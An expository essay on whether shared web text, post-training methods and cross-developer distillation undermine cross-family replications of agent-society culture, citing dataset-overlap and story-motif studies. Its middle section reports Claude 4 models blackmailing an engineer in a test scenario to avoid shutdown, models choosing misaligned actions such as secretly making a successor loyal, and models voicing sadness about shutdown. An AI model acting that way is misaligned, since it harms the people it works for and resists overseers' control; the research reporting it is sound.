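# Shared Training Data, Distillation and the Independence of AI Model Families

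## What a replication across model families is supposed to show

Groups of AI agents that exchange messages for long enough sometimes produce religions, myths, invented names and customs, including some that are absent from their instructions. When researchers repeat such an experiment with another company's models, similar content often appears. People commonly take this result, called a cross-family replication, as evidence that the interaction between the agents produced the content. The more independent the models are, the stronger that evidence is. But competing developers use much of the same web text, train in similar ways and can train one model on another's outputs, so the similarity may come from the models' training instead.

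### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean training data, which for the leading models includes an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or a forum argument but may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

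Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs and penalise others. Many of those rewards are based on preference data, which consists of pairs or rankings of answers that show which answer is better. Some of the data in these later stages is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model and learns to imitate them.

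In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a base model must learn to simulate the characters in its training text to predict that text well, including fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. The other characters remain in the model, and the right cue can bring them out. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains why a polite assistant can still retain a great deal from science fiction.

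A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name and a line of development, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen. Because families are defined by developer, different families can be trained on some of the same text.

### Agent societies and their culture

An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps. For claims about culture, an agent society is a group of agents that exchange messages over many rounds, often with memory or shared storage. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population in sustained interaction. They hold that no system yet has all four. Their standard may suit a future science, but it would exclude the groups of three agents on which some published claims about agent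 culture are based.

One of those claims, from Jones and Hauert's *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), comes with an unusually clear definition of culture. They gave three agents a shared text store and no memory from one cycle to the next. Stored text decayed and was gone after about 16 cycles, so a name still in use well after that had survived only because agents kept reading and rewriting it. Following Dan Sperber's theory, Jones and Hauert count meaning as culture when it outlasts both the individual agents and their records. *TerraLingua* (2026) instead covers institutions, norms and reused artifacts, and *GlossoGen* (2026) covers new languages that later agents can learn.

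These definitions all concern what agents build or maintain together, but they don't settle where the material came from. A myth can persist because the agents maintain it, even if it first came from a model's training. We therefore need to distinguish inherited content, which a model brings from its training and would tend to produce without the other agents, from interactional content, which exists because of what the agents said and did to one another.

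### The archive religion and the usual inference

In an invented case, a laboratory sets up a society of agents that all run on one developer's model. Each agent forgets everything at the end of the day, but the group shares files that persist, and the prompt asks the agents to explore and to make something together. Within a few weeks they have a religion centred on a sacred archive. The agents write that whatever enters the archive lives on, appoint keepers, and recite old entries before starting work. The laboratory then swaps in models from four other developers in turn, and each time a religion forms around a sacred archive.

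The case is plausible. "Sentient Archive" was among the terms that lasted in one run by Jones and Hauert, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a religion on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with a doctrine of memory that survives in backup files.

The usual inference from such a result has two steps:

1. The archive religion recurs with models from five developers, so it is no quirk of one developer's model.
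2. It is no quirk of one developer's model, so the interaction produced it.

Step 1 is more or less sound. If the religion came from something peculiar to one company, such as a batch of fantasy novels that only it had licensed, it would be a strange coincidence for four other companies' models to produce the same religion. Step 2 does not follow, because ruling out causes found at only one developer leaves every cause common to all five, and interaction is only one of those.

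Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) use the same kind of reasoning to reach a different conclusion in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus, then asked each for five adjectives describing its current state. The adjectives were more alike across models (an average similarity of 0.657, where 1 is the maximum) than under three control prompts (0.587 to 0.628). Berg and colleagues reasoned that one would expect the three families to diverge because they were trained "independently with different corpora, architectures, and fine-tuning regimens", so their convergence suggests a shared attractor, a state towards which different models settle.

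The control prompts show that the agreement depends on what the models are asked, but not that the families are independent. Three companies ran three training programmes, but their collections of internet text can share a great many pages, and one prompt can call up the same kind of passage from each. Berg and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models draw on human self-description in their pretraining data. More importantly for the archive religion, every model in this experiment ran alone, so the content recurred across three families without any society.

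### Four explanations of recurrence

One possible explanation is that the behaviour comes from interaction. One agent calls the store an archive, another answers with reverence, a third proposes a rule about who may edit it, and such exchanges produce similar results whichever capable model takes part. Groups can do things that their members do not do alone. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point to their experiments with the naming game, in which randomly paired agents score points by choosing the same name. Agents that showed no preference when tested alone formed populations that favoured some names over others. The strength and direction of this bias differed from model to model. Their argument depends on the contrast between one agent and many, not on agreement across model families.

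Even where interaction is the cause, it can work through several processes. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) note in *Behavior is Not Enough* that a group may settle on generous contributions because its members imitate one another, because generosity benefits them, or because they share expectations about what one ought to do, and that the behaviour looks the same in each case.

The next explanation is inheritance from a common source, meaning any text, data or training method that reached two or more families and could have given them the same content. The simplest case is text. If all five models learned from the same stories about machines that guard a library, each may reproduce the archive from those stories. Marks and colleagues give an example of such borrowing. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued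 by naming the goal as making paperclips. This is the usual goal of the runaway AI in stories and thought experiments, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, apply this explanation to the naming game. The original study found convergence in every model it tested. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. They argue that agents that converge because they influence one another look the same from outside as agents that reproduce the behavior described in the research literature on such games.

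Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that an agent that knows the game still cannot tell which name should win, since the names are interchangeable, and that a small committed minority could overturn a name the population had already settled on. This is a good answer for the naming game, but it does not apply to the archive religion. A sacred archive is not an interchangeable label, and the training text of any large model contains plenty about gods, scriptures and libraries.

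A common source can also be a training method. If all five developers reward answers that are earnest, orderly and careful about records, their models might drift towards reverence for an archive without having read about one. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports a result that points this way. Eight models from six developers answered a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and as a group they scored below the human average on all four scales. The base model of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, but its post-trained version scored below that range on all three, close to the other developers' models. Post-training therefore seems to have moved this model towards the others. However, this is a single pair, and Meta's post-training includes human preference data, so the comparison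 cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

The remaining possibility is that the experiment itself produced the similar results, since all five runs used the same prompt, the same tools and the same criteria for what counts as a religion. In the invented case, the agents forget everything each night but the files remain. This makes the file store the most important object in their world from the start, and it would be surprising if a model attached no significance to it. Jones and Hauert saw the setup influence behavior in similar ways. Their prompt gave the number of the current cycle, and in almost every run the agents soon began naming their files by cycle number. When the instruction changed from explore and play to research, create and play, the runs tended to open with project management or imitation academic papers.

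The results of Muralidharan and colleagues are a warning that an effect that replicates across model families can come from a question the experimenters asked rather than from the agents' talk with one another. In their experiment, twelve agents played a game of contributions to a common pot, with models from four families. One change raised contributions in all four families. The experimenters privately asked each agent, every round, what others typically give and what one ought to give, and later fed the answers back to the agent. The increase ranged from 0.58 to 1.39 points on a ten-point scale. The effect of adding group discussion did not replicate, since it raised the estimate for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it for the other three.

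The set-up also includes the judge, which is often a language model that classifies the output, as in Berg and colleagues' study. A judge that readily classifies a solemnly worded filing system as religious will do so for all five model families. Vocabulary borrowed from human life makes this easier, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks students to evaluate such borrowed concepts critically.

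These explanations can combine, because conversation may bring out a theme that came from training. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations can move a model away from its default persona, and the characters it moves towards come from its training text. Models from five different families could produce the same theme in conversation if their training data came from the same source. In that case, an agent working alone on a bland task would never mention a sacred archive and the society would produce one every time, even though the idea came from training. Conversation with a partner may not be the only trigger, either. Berg and colleagues say that their findings come closest to what Anthropic observed when two copies of Claude talked freely and drifted into spiritual language, yet they needed only one model and a prompt.

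### When two results are independent evidence

Two results are independent evidence if, for someone who already knows which explanation is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. Write H for an explanation and R₁ and R₂ for the two results. Then

P(R₂ | R₁, H) = P(R₂ | H)

must hold for every explanation under consideration. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The condition on H is essential. Without it hardly any two results would qualify, since a first success makes a hypothesis more credible and a second success more likely, and there is nothing wrong with that. The trouble comes from any connection that remains when H no longer varies.

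Two newspapers might both report that a bridge has collapsed when it is still standing. If each paper sent its own reporter, both reporters must have made a mistake, and one mistake does not make the other more likely. That is why two independent reports are better evidence than one. If both papers relied on a single wire report, one mistake at the agency could produce both stories. Someone who knows the bridge is standing and sees the false story in the first paper can then expect it in the second. A third and fourth paper that subscribe to the same agency would add almost no evidence.

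The same reasoning applies to the archive religion. Suppose the first family produces it even though interaction plays no part. Then something in that model's training or in the laboratory's prompt is responsible, and the same cause may well be at work in the second family's run. The first result makes the second more likely, so the two results fail the test of independence.

Replacing "interaction had nothing to do with it" with a more definite explanation can make the results pass the test, but it does not make the replication more useful. Suppose all five training sets contained the same stories about sacred archives, and every model absorbed them. Each family's result is then close to certain, and learning one hardly changes the probability of the next, so the results pass. But this explanation predicts five archive religions about as firmly as interaction does, so the results cannot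 favour either explanation.

Model families can be partly independent. A fifth family that shares only some of its training with the other four may still add evidence, just as a newspaper that prints a wire report adds something if it also calls the police. Lopez-Sola and colleagues wrote that their eight models "are not independent draws", and they reported how often the models agreed and how far each one shifted from its own baseline. How independent five families are depends on how they were trained, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how developers make most of the advanced models.

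## Tracing shared text: web crawls, science fiction and preference data

The clearest proof that two model families have a common source would be the same web page in both pretraining sets, or the same preference pairs in both sets of post-training data. For most leading models, only the developers could produce that proof. Outside researchers have to work indirectly, by comparing the public datasets that many developers use, training small models on altered data, and searching the training text of the few developers that publish it.

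### One crawl and many filters

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit in California that has been copying web pages since 2008 and giving the copies away. It says its archive holds more than 10 petabytes, and it adds a new crawl about once a month, usually of more than two billion pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) traces more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens (words and word fragments) to Common Crawl. Common Crawl also cites a Mozilla Foundation count of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, at least 64% of which were trained on filtered versions of its data.

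The raw crawl is full of menus, error messages, repeated text and abuse, so developers filter it before training. They keep the languages they want, drop pages that contain blocked words, remove duplicates, and often use a classifier to pick out pages that resemble a set they consider good. For Pile-CC, a popular dataset, the good set consisted of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Filtering takes work, so many developers reuse versions that somebody else has made. Another reason is comparability. According to Baack, the BigScience project, which built an open multilingual model, included a filtered Common Crawl partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

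Even the filters can have a common origin. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small model from Hugging Face, reports that a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, two filtered crawls, worked well for English web text. FineWeb-Edu contains pages that a classifier judged educational, and that classifier was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. Meta's model therefore influenced which pages Hugging Face's model was trained on.

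Shared text is harder to trace for the largest companies. According to Baack, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI run their own crawlers. Two crawlers covering the same web will collect many of the same pages, but nobody outside the companies can say how many, or how those pages were then filtered. The claim that GPT, Claude and Gemini share pretraining text is an inference from the fact that there is only one public web. The inference is strong for famous books and widely copied pages, but weak for an obscure forum.

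### How much the datasets overlap

The measured overlap between public datasets depends heavily on what counts as the same text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for identical documents and found that the largest overlaps among three or more datasets covered less than 1% of the documents in any of them. But exact matching can miss shared text. Google's C4 dataset and the English part of its successor, mC4, come from overlapping crawl data, and the English part of mC4 is about ten times larger. If it contained all of C4, C4's documents would make up about a tenth of it. The paper found a share of 0.04%, probably because the two collections format the same pages differently.

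Looser matching finds more shared text. In *Zyda-2* (2024), removing duplicates across four merged English datasets cut about 11% of the tokens. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, merged the main public web datasets for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and treated two documents as duplicates if their estimated similarity, based on shared five-character sequences, was above 0.8. Removing the duplicates shrank the Arabic collection by 41%, from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion, and the Turkish and Hindi collections by similar proportions. One dataset made from Arabic PDF files lost under 2% of its documents, while another Arabic dataset lost nearly half.

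Alrashed and Orabona use the duplication to select pages. They treat each dataset's filter as an independent vote on whether a page is good, and keep the pages that appear in at least two datasets. The models they trained on those pages did well, so the votes carry information. But the votes are not all independent, because one of the datasets, CulturaX, was assembled partly from another, the multilingual version of C4. Some of the agreement between these two is therefore a result of copying.

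Different filters produce different datasets from the same crawl. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares two quality classifiers on a single crawl and finds that they share only 368 of their top 1,000 web domains. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small model to identify whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, all filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Text written by models trained on these datasets had the same distinguishing features. Two developers can therefore start from one crawl and produce measurably different models.

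A count of shared documents is the wrong measure for the archive religion. The plot of a famous film appears in reviews, encyclopedia entries, fan sites and arguments about its ending, so two datasets could both contain it hundreds of times without sharing a page. Filtering can make a subject rarer. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier favours education and history and reduces the share of entertainment, film and theatre. But a filter would have to remove nearly every retelling to keep the plot from a model altogether.

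### Stories about thinking machines

The themes that observers report from agent societies are familiar from older fiction. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people who live inside a vast machine come to worship it and treat its manual as a holy book. In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), engineers link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God, and the machine replies that now there is. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer make contact and develop a language that their builders cannot follow. In Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), monks guard an archive of scientific papers that they no longer understand. Machines that become self-aware are also common in fiction.

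There is a lot of writing about AI besides fiction, including news stories, essays about risk and technical papers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much writing about AI a general web dataset contains. To remove such text, Tice and colleagues built a list of terms that included 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, as well as AI companies and technical terms. They also flagged any document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". In total, they flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. That is an overestimate, because they preferred false alarms to misses. Much of what they flagged was not fiction, including a news report about a public meeting on military ethics.

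A model in an agent society may draw on this material because of its prompt, which describes it as an AI, often among other AIs, with limited memory and free time. Many stories begin like that, but few ordinary documents do. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic discuss why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that an unfamiliar name separates the model from the character it learned in post-training. Agents in a society often have invented names too.

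### Adding and removing text about AI

Experiments that vary such text provide evidence that it changes behaviour. Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), each on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on the ordinary web data and one on the filtered data. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of extra documents, written by language models, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one set and well in the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The questions came from articles and podcasts about AI risk and from a textbook. The extra documents were written to match only the article questions.

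| Version of the model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Because the versions differ mainly in their text about AI, the gaps between them are good evidence that such text affects how a model behaves when it plays the role of an AI. Some of the effect remained after the same post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. But the effect of bad examples was small, and it disappeared on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about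 badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one, so we can't assume that pretraining text affects behavior in proportion to its amount. Each version was also trained only once, so part of the smaller gaps could be chance.

The experiment is better evidence about AI text in general than about fiction, because the filter removed news reports and programming guides along with the novels. Tice and colleagues also tested fiction separately by adding stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues got better results when they trained Claude models on stories, written by a language model, in which AIs acted in line with Anthropic's published principles. Training on a large set of documents about those principles, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate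 from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues suggest that their stories worked less well because fiction spends many words on scenery and plot, and because their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. The Anthropic stories also described the AI's reasons for acting. The results suggest that fiction can change how a capable model behaves, though neither team measured the effect of removing only existing science fiction.

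None of these studies had agents interact or looked for a religion. The idea that stories about machine gods lead agents to found churches is an extrapolation from multiple-choice questions and blackmail scenarios, and the evidence for it is mixed. The extra documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment hardly changed the models' scores on five broad personality traits, so text about AI can have narrow effects. By contrast, *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that claimed consciousness. The models then also expressed sadness about shutdown and a wish for lasting memory, neither of which the text had mentioned. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in models from Qwen and DeepSeek. A wish for lasting memory is close to reverence for an archive, and it appeared here because the models had learned to claim consciousness.

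Tice and colleagues have released their models, so in principle someone could run societies of the filtered and unfiltered versions and compare their myths. But models of this size cannot handle tools or long contexts, which most agent societies require.

### Elias and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) has come closest to tracing a story that models share back to its source. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models to write a story, with no further instructions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes with all its training data. They used five wordings of the request and repeated each 1,000 times per model, which produced 20,000 stories totalling 12.8 million words.

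Hamilton and Mimno used another model to extract the characters' first names, their occupations and the settings. They kept words that at least two of the four models used, then found the small group that covered the most stories. It contained 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations including keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appears in 51.2%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

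The selection rule favours words that models share, so using the list as proof of similarity would be circular. The rates for each model are better evidence. The rate of "lighthouse" ranges from 1,328 per million words (GPT) to 9,012 (Claude), compared with 5.5 in novels. The names are spread much less evenly across models, with Elias appearing mostly in Gemini's output and Mara mostly in GPT's.

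Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source. They checked 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, amateur stories from Reddit, and OLMo 3's training text, in which they used a classifier to separate fiction from the rest. The table gives some of the results in occurrences per million words.

| Word | Stories by all four models | Stories by OLMo alone | Novels | Fiction in OLMo's web data | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data |
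|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The models use "Elias" about 900 times as often as novelists do and 46 times as often as the stories in OLMo's post-training data. The second ratio is a little unfair because it compares the output of four models with the data of one, and Gemini produces most of the Eliases. OLMo's own stories are the proper comparison. They still contain "Elias" about 17 times as often as the post-training fiction and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often, so the overuse remains unexplained.

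The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 (just under 4%) had any of the 11 words. Most of the others came from real users' conversations with ChatGPT and included a lot of fan fiction and adult material. The words became more common in the later stages of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the example answers, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning. In one set of exercises in following several instructions at once, they appeared in 20.4% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets combined with powerful training algorithms can have an outsized influence.

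Searching training text for a theme is an unreliable way to rule out common ancestry. Suppose a researcher finds that sacred archives are very rare in a public crawl and concludes that five model families could not have learned the archive religion from shared text. The same reasoning would rule out shared text as the source of the lighthouse theme, which is rare in the crawl and in novels, and uncommon even in the data that probably made it popular. A high count shows that a model had the opportunity to learn a theme, but a low count is only weak evidence that it had none.

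Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but they did not retrain OLMo without those documents to see whether the lighthouses disappeared from its stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Where the data consisted of pairs of answers, Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred one. Preference training works on the difference between the two, so if the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not train a model to write more of them.

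The link to the other three developers is conjecture. Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models used this preference data, but they could examine only OLMo's. The uneven spread of the names also counts somewhat against a single shared dataset, which would probably pass on the name Elias along with the lighthouses. Some models may instead have learned the pattern by training on stories from a rival's model.

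### Shared data or a shared method

The same lighthouse could also appear in four families because their developers train in similar ways. Each base model has read a few lighthouse stories somewhere on the web, and each developer's post-training then picks them out. To see whether this is plausible, it helps to know how strongly post-training can amplify something rare. In the standard theory of preference training, the ideal result is

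p_after(story) ∝ p_before(story) × exp(r(story) / β)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of a story before and after training, r is the reward it earns, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If lighthouse stories earn Δ more reward than other stories, training multiplies the odds of getting one by exp(Δ/β).

Hamilton and Mimno checked 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit and found a lighthouse in 235 of them, or 0.09%. If a model started from that rate, its odds of including a lighthouse would have to rise by a factor of about 1,160 for half of its stories to have one. That requires a reward advantage of about 7β. If lighthouses were ten times rarer at the start, the required advantage would rise only to about 9.4β, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. These numbers are only illustrative, since the starting rate is a guess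 and real training stops well short of the ideal that the formula describes. They show how a theme can go from almost none of a model's stories to half of them without an enormous preference for it.

It is less clear why lighthouses would earn the extra reward. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the gentle, generic stories. But for avoidance alone to raise stories with a core word from 4% to 88% of the total, a model would have to drop more than 99% of all the others, and far fewer than that can be unsuitable. Mozo Quesada and colleagues point to research on typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. That fits the lighthouse only if raters find the tone familiar, since the subject is so unusual.

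In their own experiments, they collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and tried several ways to stop the models from reusing the same names. When they gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models repeated new ones instead. This gives some support to the idea that models reuse a few names because of how they were trained or how they generate text, while the training data helps determine which names.

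A study of ordinary vocabulary offers a more direct test of what happens after pretraining. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, took six model families from six developers and compared the base model in each with its post-trained version. They gave every model the first half of 42,000 medical abstracts from before the release of ChatGPT, had it write the rest, and checked whether a given word appeared in a 50-word stretch of the result. The overuse score is the share of the model's stretches that contain the word minus the share of the human ones. To estimate how much of the overuse arose after pretraining, they calculated

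shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

where H, B and I are the shares for the human text, the base model and the post-trained model. If a word appears in 10% of human stretches, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the post-trained model's, the shift is 0.08 − 0.02, or 0.06.

Averaged over the families, base models already overused "suggest" by 0.096, and their post-trained versions overused it by 0.093. But post-trained models overused "furthermore" by 0.077, with a shift score of 0.075, so nearly all of that overuse arose after pretraining. "Additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" followed much the same pattern as "furthermore". Post-training therefore pushed models from different developers towards some of the same words, as we would expect if the developers shared methods.

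The test does not establish what explains the lighthouses. It compares models before and after all of post-training, so it cannot separate the effects of preference training and the example answers. Like the comparison of the two Llama versions, it cannot separate method from data. The words it picks out were also already common in scientific writing. Juzek and colleagues conclude that models amplify wording that was already typical, and they acknowledge that their scores are less sensitive to rare words. A word that rose from one stretch in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would score only about 0.001, far below the top of their list. A cleaner test would be to train one base model on two unrelated sets of preference data. If lighthouses appeared both times, the method and the base model would be enough to explain them.

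For the archive religion, comparing training stages would be more useful than searching the crawl. A researcher could give base models and their post-trained versions the same neutral opening, with no other agents present, and see whether keepers and archives become more common after post-training. Hamilton and Mimno's stories offer a hint of the result, since their recurring characters included restorers, collectors and caretakers as well as lighthouse keepers and librarians. The models were working alone and had only been asked for a story, yet they often wrote about people who look after things. A society of agents that appoints keepers for its archive is not very different from those stories.

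## Tracing distillation between developers

Two model families could share the lighthouse even if their developers had no web pages in common in their training data, because one model may have trained on the other's answers. In 2026, companies, government agencies and journalists published a good deal about who distils from whom. Most of it describes American models as teachers and Chinese models as students, and most of it is about practical skills such as writing code.

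### From probabilities to text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation in 2015. In their version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Suppose the text so far is "She was the keeper of the", and the teacher gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.6, "archive" 0.3 and "bees" 0.1. The student sees all three numbers, and training reduces

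L_match = −Σ p_T(w) log p_S(w)

where p_T(w) and p_S(w) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the word w, and the sum runs over all words.

Developers now mostly train the student on text that the teacher has written. The student sees one word, w*, which the teacher happened to choose, and training reduces

L_text = −log p_S(w*)

A single example shows the student only that "lighthouse" was one possible choice. But the teacher writes "lighthouse" six times in ten and "archive" three times in ten, so over many examples the average of L_text equals L_match. With enough text, the student moves towards the same probabilities with either loss. It will pick up the teacher's frequent habits but may miss its rarer choices.

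In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the OLMo models, explains how distillation has changed. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal the probabilities that the 2015 method needs, so outsiders can collect only text. Lambert prefers to call today's practice "synthetic data" and considers it perhaps the most useful everyday tool for improving a model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, however, can read its probabilities.

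### How one family's text reaches another

The most direct way to distill a rival's model is to send it many questions and train on the answers. A developer can also train on answers that somebody else collected. OLMo 3, for example, learned from GPT's writing through a public dataset of ChatGPT users' conversations.

A model can also influence another by judging its answers. If Claude scores a student model's answers and training rewards high scores, the student learns to give the kinds of answers Claude scores highly, even if it never trains on text Claude wrote. Two model families that both use Claude as a judge could therefore shift in the same direction, and searching their training text for Claude's phrases would not detect it.

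Distillation can also happen less visibly through data vendors, which sell example answers and ratings to developers. A researcher at Zyphra, a small American developer, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Zyphra distils from models too, and suspects that Chinese developers do so because hiring human experts is slower and far more expensive. A vendor's own writers have the same reason to use a chatbot. If they do, the vendor's data would pass that model's habits to every developer that buys it, but vendors keep their methods private, so this remains a suspicion.

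The last route is the web. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models from three families to invent experts and found that each family had its own favourite names. Claude often chose Elena Vasquez and paired her with Marcus Chen, Gemini chose Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and GPT's favourite was Elara Voss. They then searched the web and found these invented people presented as clinic staff, volcano experts and authors. On Zenodo, a public repository for research, they found 1,655 records that cite journals that do not exist, and Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author. One fabricated paper elsewhere lists Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne together, so a crawler that copied its page would collect favourite names from two families. The searches targeted these names, so they show that the route exists but don't measure how much model-written text ends up in a typical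 training set.

### The reported flows

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges and attributes almost four-fifths of them to MiniMax.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
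| Moonshot (Kimi models) | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence from account and network records, but outsiders cannot check those records. It also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If so, MiniMax quickly began distilling from the new version.

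More accusations followed. Anthropic alleged in a letter to two US senators that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, reports that OpenAI complained similarly about DeepSeek to a congressional committee and that Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

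The broadest list comes from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models each allegedly used. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

The list is more reliable about model families than about versions. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Brzozowski and Chung tested is dated 29 September 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may also have meant later updates to V3. Either way, the list does not reliably show which Claude model influenced which DeepSeek model.

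Reuters found evidence that does not depend on the accusers. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and published the results in an article that also appeared as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In several of the papers, the researchers themselves describe using American models:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further.
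- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, and trained smaller Qwen models on it.
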